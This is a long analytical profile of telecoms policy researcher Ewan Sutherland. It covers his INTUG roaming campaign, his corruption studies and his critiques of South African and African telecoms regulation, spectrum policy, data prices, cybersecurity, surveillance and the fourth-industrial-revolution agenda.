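# Ewan Sutherland: telecoms policy research and African digital regulation

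## Career in universities, a telecoms users' group and policy research

Ewan Sutherland is an independent telecommunications policy analyst. He taught in British universities until 1999, then ran the International Telecommunications Users Group (INTUG) until 2005. INTUG represents organisations that buy telecoms services. Since then he has written about regulation, corruption and digital policy, with much of this work focused on Africa. His main African affiliation is with the LINK Centre, which researches and teaches digital policy at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits) in Johannesburg.

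Telecoms specialists are read on African digital policy partly because governments have given newer subjects, such as cybersecurity, to the institutions that handle telecoms. In *Governance of Cybersecurity* (2017), Sutherland recounts that South Africa's communications minister published the first detailed draft of a national cybersecurity policy, and that the telecoms ministry later opened the hub that advises businesses and the public on cybersecurity. In June 2020, the South African parliament's communications committee held a seminar on radio spectrum, the frequencies that mobile networks need. According to the People's Assembly's record of the meeting, *Seminar on Spectrum Management* (2020), Sutherland gave all three presentations, and members asked about subjects including 5G health scares and the security of Huawei's equipment.

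For most of the twentieth century, a state monopoly ran the telephone service in most countries. Under the model that replaced it, parliament and ministers make the law and policy, a regulator licenses operators and sets and enforces rules for them, and the operators compete for customers and carry the financial risk. Much of the regulator's work concerns the former monopoly. A newcomer can rarely afford to dig up every street, so it needs lines that its largest rival owns, and the regulator decides whether the rival must share them and on what terms.

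Large businesses had their own reasons to want competition. A bank with many branches needed leased lines, which are permanent high-capacity circuits between its premises. If a monopoly supplied them, the bank could neither get a second quotation nor threaten to leave. INTUG, founded in 1974, grew out of customers like this. The group says in *Who we are* that it has led initiatives to open telecoms markets to competition.

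### University teaching

Sutherland writes on his author page at CircleID, a site about the internet industry, that he taught the business use of information technology, and policy on it, from the mid-1980s to 1999. His staff profile at the LINK Centre lists fifteen years as a full-time academic, at the universities of Wolverhampton, Westminster, Stirling and Wales. He finished as a dean at Wales. Neither page gives dates for the individual appointments.

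### INTUG, 1999 to 2005

In 1999 Sutherland became executive director of INTUG, which was then based in Brussels. Its members were mainly national associations of telecoms users in Europe, the Americas, Asia-Pacific and Africa, but also included multinational companies and some individuals. INTUG represented their interests to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms, and to the World Trade Organization, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. It wanted regulators to deliver real competition, a genuine choice of supplier, lower prices and better quality. Its 2005 list of priorities started with open access to mobile networks worldwide and also included good regulatory practice, leased lines and the digital divide.

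The best-documented campaign of these years concerned international roaming. A customer who takes a phone abroad uses a foreign network, which charges the home operator a wholesale rate; the home operator adds a margin and bills the customer. INTUG surveyed European roaming prices in 1999 and 2000 and found that the same or a similar call could cost two to ten times as much with one operator as with another. Sutherland published the results in *International roaming charges* (2001), in the journal *Telecommunications Policy*. He reported that companies had begun to take phones away from travelling staff or forbid their use abroad. The survey data interested the European Commission's competition department, which opened a formal investigation. INTUG also made a submission to an ITU study group, *International mobile roaming* (2002).

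By June 2003 he was using stronger language. He told the trade magazine Mobile Europe that the roaming market "looks very much like a cartel", and the magazine reprinted the remark three years later in *Roaming proposals*. He also spoke of evidence of price collusion. The surveys support the complaint about prices better than the charge of collusion. A tenfold spread suggests that prices had little to do with cost, but firms that collude usually charge similar prices.

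After leaving INTUG, he explained the mechanism more fully in written evidence to the House of Lords in February 2007, published as *Memorandum by Mr Ewan Sutherland*. Few customers choose an operator for its roaming prices, because roaming is a small part of a bundle with the handset, calls and messages. This removes the pressure on retail prices. At the wholesale level, operators at first exchanged customers. A British operator, for example, sent its subscribers to Spanish networks and received Spanish visitors in return. New technology then let operators steer travellers onto chosen networks, and the large groups kept the traffic among their own subsidiaries. National regulators could not easily intervene because the customer paid in one country and the wholesale charge arose in another.

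He was still scathing about the regulators. Spain's regulator had opposed European price caps, apparently because Spanish operators gained more from roaming than they lost, and Sutherland saw this as a sign of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it is supposed to control. He pointed to East Africa as proof that roaming charges were not technically necessary. The operator Celtel had abolished them for prepaid customers travelling between Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, and its competitors had worked together to match it.

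The Commission proposed caps in July 2006 and they took effect on 30 June 2007. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, had objected that prices were already falling, by 8 per cent in a year on its figures, and that caps would stifle innovation. Sutherland replied that a cap removes only excess profit, because operators remain free to charge less. According to INTUG's *Consultation on Functioning of Roaming Regulation*, several operators immediately charged the maximum of €0.49 a minute for calls made, which INTUG took as further evidence that they were not competing. In *The regulation of international mobile roaming* (2008), Sutherland concluded that competition law and the EU's standard telecoms rules had both failed, and that the political initiative of a determined commissioner had finally worked. INTUG's contribution is harder to establish, because the accounts that credit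 its campaign with a role come from INTUG and Sutherland. The caps also took effect two years after he had left INTUG.

INTUG also backed the *Common Industry Statement on Storage of Traffic Data for Law Enforcement Purposes* (2003), together with the International Chamber of Commerce, the European employers' federation UNICE and the electronics industry association EICTA. Governments were starting to require phone and internet companies to store traffic data, the records of a communication other than its content, in case the police wanted them. The proposed periods ran from three months to three years. The four organisations wanted governments to try data preservation before data retention, which covers every customer, suspected or not. Under preservation, an authority investigating a particular case asks a company not to delete specific records it already has.

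Where a country insisted on retention, they asked it to pay the additional costs, exclude the content of messages, require a warrant or something similar for access, and begin with the data that companies already kept for business purposes. They also wanted governments to exempt services where the burden would outweigh the benefit, such as corporate networks, arguing that criminals were unlikely to use these for planning. INTUG's members included companies that used such networks, so they had an interest in the exemption. The signatories treated privacy as a serious matter but gave at least as much attention to cost. Because the statement was collective, it is better evidence of INTUG's position under Sutherland than of his own opinions.

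The slides of a talk he gave at the ITU in Geneva in April 2005, *consumer protection* (2005), show his own emphasis more clearly. The talk was about the "ubiquitous network" of always-on devices and sensors that constantly analyse a person's situation to offer relevant services. Sutherland listed familiar dangers, including spam, viruses, identity theft and stolen phones, then turned to those the new network would add. Location data reveal a person's pattern of movement, and a company can combine them with call records, profiles and the locations of family and friends. He cited European data protection authorities' concern that radio tags on goods could collect data secretly, along with the suppliers' reply that any technology can be misused.

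Liability was the hardest issue in the talk. When a service runs over several networks and many devices, nobody can say clearly who controls it, who secures it or who answers for its misuse. Sutherland asked "Who pays?" and "who goes to gaol?" Roaming made the problem worse, because a traveller's phone operates under another country's law, with different consumer rights and divided responsibilities, and companies have severe difficulty meeting data protection duties across the border. Existing protection was a mixture of contracts, codes of conduct, general law and special law. He called for a reasonable, proportionate and timely balance, but did not propose a replacement for these arrangements. He also warned against repeating the experience of spam, which had grown very large before anyone suppressed it.

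Four months later he was in South Africa to visit INTUG's member there, the Communications Users Association of South Africa. In an interview reported in Senne's *VNOs could be competition catalyst* (2005), he recommended virtual network operators, firms that buy capacity on an existing network and resell it under their own name. He said they could serve language groups or people with a shared interest whom the big operators neglected. They would also lower prices, create opportunities for local entrepreneurs and bring the network owners wholesale revenue. He said that India had doubled its number of subscribers in the eighteen months after virtual operators arrived, with the fastest growth in rural areas. The interview includes no evidence that separates their effect from other causes of growth in the Indian market.

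Sutherland also thought that the scheme did not need rigorous regulation, since a commercial agreement would govern relations between reseller and network. Vodacom, a large South African mobile operator, accepted virtual operators on much the same condition, that terms be negotiated commercially. Sutherland's position is hard to reconcile with his view that private agreements between operators caused the problems with roaming. An operator with few rivals has little reason to sell capacity cheaply to a firm that will undercut it. By 2020 he was more cautious about wholesale arrangements. According to the People's Assembly, when South African MPs asked him about a planned network that would sell only to other providers, he said that it would need a lot of regulation and that he would be surprised if a purely commercial version succeeded.

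### Posts and assignments since 2005

After INTUG, Sutherland combined visiting posts with consultancy. According to *Ewan Sutherland*, a short biography on the Italian site Key4biz, he taught for a semester at Georgetown University in Washington as a visiting professorial lecturer and was a visiting professor at the Graduate School of Telecommunication and Information Technology in Addis Ababa. The biography gives no dates for either post. The LINK Centre says he also worked in Asia, Southern Africa and Europe for governments, the ITU, the OECD and infoDev, a World Bank programme, but does not list the individual assignments. In May 2010 his article *What lies beyond the second Roaming Regulation?* described him as a research associate with 3wan.net in Brussels.

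The LINK Centre, which Wits established in 2000, does public-interest research, gives policy advice and teaches postgraduates. Sutherland gave a free seminar on broadband there during his 2005 visit. *Republic of Benin* (2011), a study of that country's telecoms sector, shows that he was using the centre as his address by August 2011. In January 2012, *Corruption in telecommunications* (2012) listed a second address, the Research Centre in Information, Law and Society (CRIDS) at the University of Namur in Belgium. LINK's profile calls him a visiting professor at CRIDS.

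His title at Wits depends on the source. He appears as a visiting adjunct professor in the TechCentral news story *Corruption rife in global telecoms* (2012), his own 2017 cybersecurity article and the 2020 parliamentary record. One undated LINK profile has "Associate Professor" at the top and "LINK Research Associate" in the text. A second profile, also headed *Ewan Sutherland*, has only "Research Associate". None of these titles shows that he held a full-time chair. Neither profile mentions Research ICT Africa, a research network that works on similar questions of digital policy and regulation, and whether he has held a post there is unconfirmed.

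### Publications by theme and period

Sutherland's earlier work is mainly about roaming, from the 2001 article to the 2010 review of the European rules. He also wrote about fixed networks. *Unbundling Local Loops* (2009) compares how countries have opened the lines into homes and offices to competing firms. His roaming research moved to African markets in 2011, as the LINK Centre's *Governance, Policy & Regulation Featured Publications* shows.

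Corruption then became one of Sutherland's main subjects. In his general article of 2012, he argued that telecoms policies had greatly increased the risk of corruption without matching safeguards, and he followed his study of Benin with a series on other countries. *Bribery and corruption in telecommunications* (2015), on Kenya, deals with front companies that hide conflicts of interest. He used the same main title for studies of Azerbaijan (2015), where he found that the president's family controlled one of three mobile operators and had a stake in another, and Nigeria (2018), where two operators had built extensive networks despite pervasive corruption. The studies draw on documents such as court cases. Sutherland considered interviews with the principals impracticable in Kenya, so his evidence is best where a prosecutor or court had already examined the case. Anti-corruption specialists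 have taken up his argument, and U4's *Overview of corruption in the telecommunications sector* cites him on the missing safeguards in privatisation.

Sutherland also wrote about British telecoms. *Devolution and the Regulatory State* (2012) examines broadband under devolved government, and in blog posts such as *United Kingdom* (2016) he considered what Brexit and Scottish independence would mean for telecoms law.

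Sutherland's work on Africa broadened from 2016. *The independence of telecommunication regulators* (2016) examines why African heads of state keep so much power over the sector, and *The International Business of Mobile Telecommunications* (2017) follows the operators' expansion across the continent. The cybersecurity article also appeared in 2017. *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2019), published in the political science journal *Politikon*, examines the South African government's use of that slogan for a group of new technologies. In 2021, he and Lucienne Abrahams, LINK's director, wrote a policy brief on South African spectrum regulation.

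## Telecoms regulation in Africa: regulators, prices and radio spectrum

Sutherland's writing on African telecoms starts from the risk of investing in networks, which are expensive to build and cannot be moved. Once a network is built, a government can force prices down, raise licence fees or favour a rival. Investors who foresee this build less or stay away. An independent regulator reassures them because ministers, the head of state and competing operators cannot order it to change the rules. Courts hear appeals against the regulator's decisions, and parliament oversees its work.

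### The independence argument

In *The independence of telecommunication regulators*, Sutherland traces the model of the independent regulator to the United States. American regulators work within a system of checks and balances and follow procedures set by a general statute. Companies lobby hard before a decision and often go to court after it. The European Commission later promoted the model through a series of reforms. Member states delegated powers to their regulators, while European directives and cooperation among the regulators strengthened the regulators' independence.

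African governments adopted the same design to attract investment. According to Sutherland, they lacked the institutional endowment behind it, meaning the courts, parliaments, civil services and customs that make a ruler accept limits. Heads of state therefore kept much more of the power and delegated only limited functions to a regulatory authority that hardly anyone believed to be independent. Operators saw who made the decisions, so they lobbied the head of state and struck deals with him, "leaving the regulatory authority for show".

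Sutherland (2016), in *China and Africa*, reports that African governments took most of their telecoms policy from the European Union but did not collect the data or use the competition analyses, impact assessments and public consultations that the EU considers essential. Regulators instead put great effort into registering the owners of SIM cards, with no evidence that prosecutors used the records. Operators negotiated with presidents and ministers, and consumers often had no part in the talks. Sutherland concludes that these countries are "not regulatory states", because the means of holding anyone to account are weak or absent.

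This generalisation about a whole continent fits some countries better than others. Botswana made its regulator independent and later reversed the decision, much as he would expect. In Tanzania, by contrast, independent regulation seems to have encouraged a wider variety of technologies and a faster move to advanced ones.

Statistical studies support part of the argument. Wallsten, an economist at Stanford University and the World Bank, examined thirty countries in Africa and Latin America between 1984 and 1997. Competition was associated with more telephone lines and cheaper local calls. Privatisation of the former monopoly was associated with fewer lines, but an independent regulator substantially reduced that loss. Maiorano and Stern studied thirty low- and middle-income countries from 1990 to 2004 and tried to separate the effect of regulation from that of a country's institutions in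 general. They still found that regulatory institutions increased the spread of telecoms.

Both results suggest that regulators in poorer countries do make a difference. But both are averages, so they don't show whether a president or a regulator took the decisions in a particular country. Data on 29 developing and 23 developed countries from 1985 to 1999 bear more directly on institutional endowment. Political accountability was associated with higher output and efficiency in telecoms, and the effect was larger in the developing countries. The evidence therefore supports Sutherland's claim that institutions matter more strongly than it supports his claim that regulators hardly matter.

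Sutherland's research shows that mobile phones spread across Africa almost regardless of how well governments regulated them. *China and Africa* reports solid growth even in the countries with the fewest phones, except Eritrea. Operators in small or war-torn states copied business models that had worked nearby, above all prepaid service, which lets poor customers control their spending. Ethiopia and the Comoros rejected the standard reforms and kept state-owned operators, and Chinese companies took over much of the building and running of the networks. Ethiopia financed this with loans from Chinese development banks. If access can grow without good regulation, bad regulation should do its damage mainly through prices. Sutherland does find that prices varied between African countries far more than costs did, and he blames a lack of competition and of rules that might substitute for it.

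Prices sometimes fell without a regulator's help. Sutherland's 2011 paper on African roaming describes the scheme that Celtel, later renamed Zain, began in East Africa. The company extended roaming without surcharges to an area larger than the European Union, and MTN, Orange and Vodafone felt obliged to respond. Regional groups of governments and regulators had achieved nothing significant. Zambia was the exception for several years, because its government refused to let Zain have its own international gateway. The refusal was officially for national security, but it also forced mobile operators to pay the state company Zamtel for their international traffic while the government prepared to privatise it.

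### Two decades of reform in South Africa

South Africa is a demanding test of Sutherland's general argument because it has stronger courts and a more active parliament than many of the other countries the argument covers. His review of the first twenty years of ANC government, *Governance of Telecommunications* (2014), reports a dramatic rise in access to telephones and credits it to two mobile operators, MTN and Vodacom. He criticised the state's policymaking, regulation and collection of statistics, as well as the performance of three companies in which it had a stake: Telkom, Infraco and Sentech. Telkom, the former monopoly, had admitted abusing its dominance. He also faulted parliament for failing to hold these bodies to account. He still thought the future was promising, because commercial operators were working to meet the demand for wireless broadband.

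Mondliwa and Paremoer (2016), in *South Africans pay the price for a poorly regulated telecoms sector*, describe such failures in South Africa. The government licensed Neotel in 2005 to compete with Telkom. Neotel expected to receive the fibre networks of the state's transport and electricity companies, but the government created Infraco to own them, so Neotel had to start from nothing. By 2013 it had 6,500 kilometres of fibre, compared with Telkom's 105,000. Telkom also charged smaller competitors so much for lines that they struggled to match its retail prices. The competition authorities twice found against Telkom for anticompetitive conduct. Since 2007, government policy had included rules to open essential infrastructure to competitors, but nobody had put them into effect.

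Mondliwa and Paremoer, who worked at the University of Johannesburg's competition centre, also describe a clear success for the regulator, ICASA. In 2011 it decided to cut the termination rate, the fee that a caller's operator pays to the operator of the person who answers, and to set it in a way that favoured smaller operators. High rates hurt small networks most, because most of their customers' calls go to people on larger ones. The rate fell by R1.09, and Vodacom passed on 81 per cent of the reduction to its customers and MTN 91 per cent. The researchers estimate that those customers saved R47.2 billion between 2010 and 2015.

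Hawthorne and Grzybowski (2019) reached a similar result with a different method. They used survey data to estimate how much South African consumers had benefited from regulation and from new operators entering the market, and found that regulation had helped significantly more. People with high incomes and people in cities gained most. The cuts in termination rates explain about 60 per cent of the fall in contract prices between 2009 and 2017, after allowing for quality, but only about 30 per cent of the fall in the prepaid prices that poor customers usually pay.

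ICASA is hard to describe as a regulator that exists for show, given this record, but a milder version of Sutherland's argument does fit. The regulator had real powers but used them unevenly, and politicians had too much influence over it. *Economic Regulation of the Telecommunications Sector in South Africa*, a study of ICASA's work from 2009 to 2014, recommends more insulation from political interference and proper funding from industry levies and fees.

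### The campaign against mobile data prices

As customers switched from calls to the internet, the argument about prices turned to mobile data. The campaign group amandla.mobi launched its "Data Must Fall" petition in 2016 and followed it with protests and submissions to public inquiries. Sutherland wrote a paper on the campaign for the August 2021 conference of the South African Association of Political Studies.

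The campaigners had good evidence for their complaint. Research ICT Africa's *Dominant operators' data prices remain static* (2018) compared the price of the cheapest prepaid gigabyte in 49 African countries and ranked South Africa 35th. Telkom's gigabyte, at R99 (US$8.28), cost about seven times as much as the cheapest in Egypt and about three times as much as those in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria. In a 2017 survey, 47 per cent of South Africans over fifteen did not use the internet. Of these, about 36 per cent could not afford a suitable device and 15 per cent found the service too expensive.

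Poor customers also paid more per megabyte. According to Research ICT Africa, MTN and Cell C charged R29 for 100 megabytes and R149 for a gigabyte, each valid for a month, so the smaller bundle cost about twice as much per megabyte. A new operator, Rain, charged a flat five cents a megabyte, but its service required a newer phone and covered only some cities. Vodacom and MTN together held more than 80 per cent of the market. They could afford to invest heavily in coverage and quality, which kept customers from leaving for cheaper networks.

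The Free Market Foundation, a South African think tank, argued that the country's prices were not among the highest in the world (McLeod, *Data must fall?*, 2016), though they could still rank poorly within Africa. Despite its prices, South Africa had a larger share of its people online than any other African country in the 2017 survey.

The Competition Commission, which enforces competition law across the whole economy, made the decisive intervention. In December 2019 it found competition in the mobile market inadequate. Its head accused the large operators of a "bias against the poor" and gave them two months to act or face prosecution, New Frame reported. From April 2020, MTN and Vodacom cut the price of a gigabyte by a third, from R149 to R99. *Despite Reduction in Mobile Data Tariffs, Data Still Expensive in South Africa* attributes the cut to the threat of prosecution and rejects the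 impression that it was a response to the pandemic. A TechCentral commentary said many believed the telecoms regulator should have dealt with the surcharge on small prepaid bundles years earlier.

Sutherland took much the same view when he spoke to MPs in June 2020. According to the People's Assembly record, he said that the Commission's threat had worked and that the later mobile entrants, Cell C and Telkom, had made little impact on the two leaders. He did not think the companies were entirely to blame. He said that ICASA lacked either market data or the capacity to obtain them, and that it should have gone to Parliament if the Electronic Communications Act of 2005 had stood in its way.

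This diagnosis concerns information, skills and law more than presidential power, which sets it apart from his general argument about Africa. Mr Mackenzie, an MP from the opposition Democratic Alliance, defended the regulator, saying that ICASA was conducting a market review with limited powers, whereas the Competition Commission had a wider mandate and could work faster. Sutherland did not settle which of his explanations was right. Lucienne Abrahams, his colleague at the LINK Centre, told the meeting that he was discussing the MPs' questions without answering them satisfactorily.

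### Radio spectrum

At parliamentary hearings in September 2016, the operators blamed high prices on a "spectrum crunch" in large urban areas, according to *Data must fall*, published by CCRED, the University of Johannesburg's competition centre.

This has a sound technical basis. A mast can carry only so much traffic on a given amount of spectrum. When customers want more data, an operator can use more spectrum at its existing masts or build more masts that each serve a smaller area. Roughly, twice the traffic needs twice the spectrum or twice the masts, and masts are expensive. Low frequencies travel a long way and pass through walls, so a few masts can cover a rural district. High frequencies carry more data, but some reach less than a kilometre. A government that delays assigning suitable spectrum therefore adds to the cost of the network, which leads to higher prices or worse coverage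 for customers.

South Africa took years to release frequencies that mobile operators wanted, partly because television occupied some of them and the country was slow to complete the switch to digital broadcasting. Research ICT Africa reported in 2018 that operators were running 4G on less suitable spectrum from earlier generations, which raised their costs. Ministers and the regulator, ICASA, also competed for control. ICASA tried to hold an auction in 2016, but the telecoms minister went to court and stopped it. According to Polity, a later minister, Stella Ndabeni-Abrahams, said in 2019 that government "cannot be excluded" from spectrum licensing because of its importance to the whole economy. A government has a legitimate interest in how the country uses a scarce public resource, but operators need to know which body will decide, and when, so that they can plan their networks.

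A shortage of spectrum cannot fully explain the price of data. MTN and Vodacom cut the price of a gigabyte by a third under threat of prosecution, before they had any new permanent spectrum. The shortage also does not explain why a megabyte costs twice as much in a small bundle as in a large one.

During the pandemic, ICASA quickly lent operators extra spectrum free of charge, on licences that would expire by the end of November 2020. MPs asked Sutherland at the June seminar whether this should continue. He recommended negotiating with the National Treasury to extend the arrangement in the hope that the economy would recover, and noted that Britain's income tax had also begun as a temporary measure. He also wanted a detailed analysis of the market.

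He doubted that new licences alone would bring more competition. MTN and Vodacom had been building their networks since 1993, and a newcomer would need much time and money to match them. Few international groups were interested. He thought Telkom was not earning enough from its mobile business to justify a large bid. He told the committee that the dominance of MTN and Vodacom would have been easier to deal with ten years earlier, but that something had to happen now. He called for structural changes to the market without specifying them.

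The government's preferred remedy was a wholesale open access network, a new company that would receive sought-after spectrum and sell capacity to other providers. Some MPs also hoped to bring owners from historically excluded groups into the industry. Sutherland questioned whether the providers had enough money to support a national network and whether the five years allowed by law were enough to recover the investment. He also asked whether ICASA had ever regulated wholesale access successfully. An ICASA executive at the seminar acknowledged that such networks had run into difficulties around the world and asked how South Africa could avoid them. Sutherland advised a clear timetable, a market analysis and a study of earlier failures. One of these was Sentech, which the government had told to build a national wireless network but which never believed it would recover the capital.

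ICASA preferred to sell the spectrum. Its acting chairperson told the same parliamentary committee that it would auction the temporary frequencies in December 2020 and expected attractive offers, according to the South African Government's *Parliament briefed by ICASA* (2020). The auction was delayed into 2021, and operators then obtained a court order halting it. In May 2021, Sutherland and Abrahams addressed their brief on spectrum regulation to the Presidential Economic Advisory Council, which advises South Africa's president on economic policy.

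ICASA finally completed the auction in March 2022 and raised R14.4 billion. Sutherland had told Parliament that he would instead extend the temporary licences and study the market. As he had expected, the spectrum did not attract a new competitor. All six buyers already operated in South Africa, and Vodacom and MTN spent the most. He had been less accurate about Telkom, which paid about R2.1 billion.

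## From cybersecurity and privacy to the fourth industrial revolution and AI

Rival ministries and slow decisions held up the release of South Africa's radio spectrum for years. In his 2017 article, Sutherland found the same faults in the country's cybersecurity policy, which depends even more on cooperation. Every department, province and municipality holds personal data and has to secure its own systems. The government also has to persuade banks, power companies and households to take precautions, and they are unlikely to listen if government systems are insecure.

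### The cybersecurity framework

South Africa's communications minister issued a draft cybersecurity policy in 2010, and Cabinet approved it in 2012 as the National Cybersecurity Policy Framework. The government did not publish the approved version until 2015, and then in only two of the eleven official languages. Meanwhile, President Jacob Zuma moved responsibility between departments and often replaced the ministers. By 2015 the minister of state security was in charge. The head of the state security department chaired the committee that set the strategy, while the telecoms, justice, defence and public service ministries each kept part of the work.

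Sutherland thought this too complicated for a government with a poor record of coordinating its ministries. He also thought the closeness to the intelligence services limited oversight and led to possibly unnecessary secrecy. Critics already accused the State Security Agency of serving senior politicians in battles within the ANC, the governing party. Sutherland cited a press report that someone had used secret funds to spy on Cyril Ramaphosa, then deputy president, during his bid to lead the party.

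The Electronic Communications and Transactions Act of 2002 provided for a Cyber Inspectorate, whose inspectors could search premises and seize content to help the police. Ministers never issued the regulations it needed, and nobody appointed an inspector. Fifteen years later, prosecutors had brought no cases under the offences in the Act's next chapter. Sutherland was surprised that Parliament did not hold an inquiry into the failure.

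This history explains Sutherland's objection to the ITU's 2017 Global Cybersecurity Index, which placed South Africa among the "maturing" countries. He called the title disingenuous because the index measures laws and policies on paper, which cannot predict how secure a country is in practice. A country could presumably earn credit for a law like the one that created the Cyber Inspectorate. He wanted an index to measure implementation, for example through budgets, public campaigns and training. These would be better evidence, though they measure effort rather than results. He acknowledged that comparative data were scarce, and his judgement that South Africa lagged behind advanced economies rests partly on how late its laws were.

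The framework drew on policies from the European Union, NATO and the United States. Sutherland found little evidence that officials had adapted these to South Africa. They had published no risk assessment and had not considered whether the state could carry out the measures. The justice minister invited comments on a draft cybercrime bill in 2015, but the department published neither the comments nor an analysis of them, so outsiders could not tell whether it had responded to criticism. Sutherland also warned that companies selling security systems may exaggerate threats to increase profits, and that intelligence services may do so to obtain larger budgets.

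Even a well-designed policy needed staff, and South Africa had been short of technology workers for years. New privacy rules would worsen the shortage because every firm would need more security staff, and Sutherland expected the best-paying employers to attract them. The framework relied on colleges and universities to train more. Three universities had formed a cybersecurity alliance, which ran an awareness campaign and a poster competition in 2015 and then appeared to go dormant.

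Sutherland proposed that Parliament create a panel of expert advisers and a way for its committees to work together on subjects that involve several departments. Advisers could help members with technical detail but could do little about secrecy. The committee that oversees the intelligence services discusses reports on telephone interception in closed meetings and publishes no minutes.

### Data protection and surveillance

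South African courts have protected privacy since the 1950s. In a 1954 case, a radio broadcaster had agreed to let a newspaper print her photograph with an article, and the court found that using the photograph later in advertising violated her privacy. The 1996 Constitution added a right to privacy that expressly covers communications. Courts act only when someone brings a case, whereas a data protection authority can enforce general rules on every organisation that holds personal data, including people's right to know how it uses their data.

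South Africa was slow to set up a data protection authority. Sutherland recounts that the Law Reform Commission took up the subject in 2000, and the Protection of Personal Information Act followed in 2013. The government appointed the head of the Information Regulator only in 2016, and a year later the regulator was still not fully operational. He calculated that the country would have waited two decades in all and lost the experience it could have gained in that time.

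The government wanted the Act both to protect privacy and to attract call centres and other outsourced work. The Act broadly matches European law because European rules restrict the transfer of personal data to countries without comparable protection. It exempts processing by public bodies for national security, defence and public safety, and separately exempts processing for Cabinet. Sutherland found the Cabinet exemption obscure. He thought the security exemption left the intelligence services almost unrestricted, subject to the Constitution, until someone took them to court.

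They already had considerable powers. A 2002 law created one centre for domestic interception and another that monitored foreign communications in bulk. It also required customers to register their SIM cards, which gave the state something close to a national identity database. An official review found in 2008 that the bulk monitoring centre could carry out mass surveillance that no law regulated. In 2016 the UN Human Rights Committee criticised the 2002 law for its low threshold for surveillance and its broad data retention. INTUG had asked governments in 2003 to avoid such retention if preserving specific records would be enough.

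A judge had to approve domestic interceptions. Sutherland reproduces figures showing 150 new applications from the police and 28 from the State Security Agency, which he considered remarkably few for a country with so much crime. The low numbers are weak evidence on their own, since the police may have made few requests. His case is stronger for surveillance that the judge's reports did not cover. The police and intelligence services used IMSI-grabbers, devices that imitate a mobile mast and collect the details of nearby phones, apparently without a policy or legal basis. Parliament did not investigate their misuse, even after someone used one to jam mobile signals there.

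South Africa has since filled some of these gaps. The Information Regulator gained full enforcement powers in July 2021 and fined the justice department R5 million in 2023. Most of a new Cybercrimes Act took effect in December 2021. In February 2021 the Constitutional Court ruled that bulk interception had no lawful basis and that the 2002 law gave too little protection to privacy.

The court case brought by amaBhungane, an investigative journalism centre, largely bears out Sutherland's forecast that non-governmental organisations would have to ask the Constitutional Court to limit surveillance. However, the case was about interception, not the IMSI-grabbers he had expected. He was wrong to think that too few countries had ratified the African Union's convention on cybersecurity and data protection for it to come into force. It did so in June 2023.

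In *Digital Privacy in Africa* (2018), Sutherland extended the argument to the continent. African governments had promoted telecoms and the internet for economic growth and easier access to public services. These networks also let companies and states collect and analyse data on customers, their locations and their transactions, and link it to other data. Governments had enthusiastically created telecoms regulators but had rarely set up data protection authorities, and they had been slow to establish centres that collect information on cyberattacks.

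Different incentives probably explain much of this pattern. A telecoms regulator reassured foreign investors, even when the president kept the real power. A data protection authority offers investors less and can restrict the government's own use of data. South Africa was an exception because it hoped to win European call-centre work, which gave it a commercial reason to act.

The 2018 paper also describes increasingly sophisticated surveillance by secret police, including IMSI-grabbers and malware that gives remote access to a device. According to *Digital Privacy in Africa*, parliaments and courts oversaw none of it. This is too sweeping for South Africa, where Sutherland himself had described a judge who approved interceptions and reported to a parliamentary committee, though he had good reason to call that oversight ineffective.

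### The fourth industrial revolution

While these basic institutions were still incomplete, the government adopted a much more ambitious programme. Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum (WEF), popularised the term "fourth industrial revolution" (4IR) in 2016. He argued that steam, electricity and computers had driven three earlier revolutions, and that a combination of newer technologies was now driving another. Ramaphosa reportedly took up the theme that year after attending the WEF's meeting in Davos, and he continued with it as president from 2018.

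The trade department commissioned a series of papers to prepare industry for 4IR, including Cunningham's *World Economic Forum and the fourth industrial revolution in South Africa* (2018). In April 2019 Ramaphosa announced a thirty-member commission to guide policy. He chaired it, with Tshilidzi Marwala, the head of the University of Johannesburg, as his deputy. Its task, according to Polity's *President Cyril Ramaphosa receives draft diagnostic report on the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2019), was to make South Africa "a smart, connected and competitive global player". Chris Adendorff, a member of the commission, told The BRICS Post that South Africa was one of only twenty countries to have appointed such a body.

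Sutherland published his criticism of the programme in the journal Politikon, online in November 2019 and in print in 2020. His sources include Schwab's book, Ramaphosa's 2018 state of the nation address, and a radio station's post about the deputy telecoms minister, who arrived for her department's budget vote with a wingsuit marked "4IR". They also include earlier economic plans, from the ANC's reconstruction programme of 1994 to the National Development Plan of 2013.

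Sutherland argued that the fourth industrial revolution (4IR) is not a revolution. According to *4IR*, a student's response to his article (Nkadimeng, 2020), he thinks the term merely covers possible changes from a set of technologies. AI is one of the eleven listed, alongside others such as 3D printing, biotechnology, 5G and quantum computing. These have little in common for a government to regulate or promote. Biotechnology needs different laws, skills and investment from driverless vehicles, so a single policy for all eleven gives officials little guidance about where to start.

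The programme, the president's main economic idea, also overlooked the state's limited ability to carry out policy, a weakness Sutherland had already identified in telecoms and cybersecurity. In the passages that Nkadimeng quotes, Sutherland writes that South African governments had struggled to develop and implement complex policies. On infrastructure he found "poor quality drafting and inadequate parliamentary scrutiny of legislation, weak regulation" and too much reliance on badly financed state companies. He noted that even MTN based the holding company for its African assets in Mauritius, partly to reduce its taxes.

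Nkadimeng concluded that South Africa should concentrate on the industrial internet of things, which connects machines and sensors in factories and mines, rather than pursue all eleven technologies. This would leave the government with fewer decisions to make. But Nkadimeng also wrote that the country would first need affordable internet access, reliable electricity, skilled workers and predictable policy, and choosing a single technology would not remove the weaknesses that Sutherland described.

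In *Fourth Industrial Revolution no quick fix* (2019), Alison Gillwald, then head of Research ICT Africa, similarly argued that the excitement was distracting South Africa from inequality and from the conditions for an inclusive digital economy. She pointed out that earlier digital technology had not reliably raised wages or productivity. In October she wrote that the government had moved attention and resources from duller but essential policies to 4IR. Donors had done the same, mostly in favour of AI, according to her Stuff article, *South Africa must harness technology* (2019). Research on what developing countries needed for digital inclusion suffered as a result.

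Gillwald's main concern was people who could not take part. In *4IR in South Africa is too important*, she called the "digital inequality paradox" arguably the country's biggest policy challenge. The paradox, as she has described it elsewhere, is that inequality can grow as more people come online, because some can use the internet to earn and learn while others can afford only a little basic use. Sutherland placed more emphasis on the quality of law and government. The two criticisms are connected, since a weak regulator is one reason data stay expensive, but a government persuaded by Gillwald would start with affordable access and digital skills, while one persuaded by Sutherland would start with better legislation and regulators.

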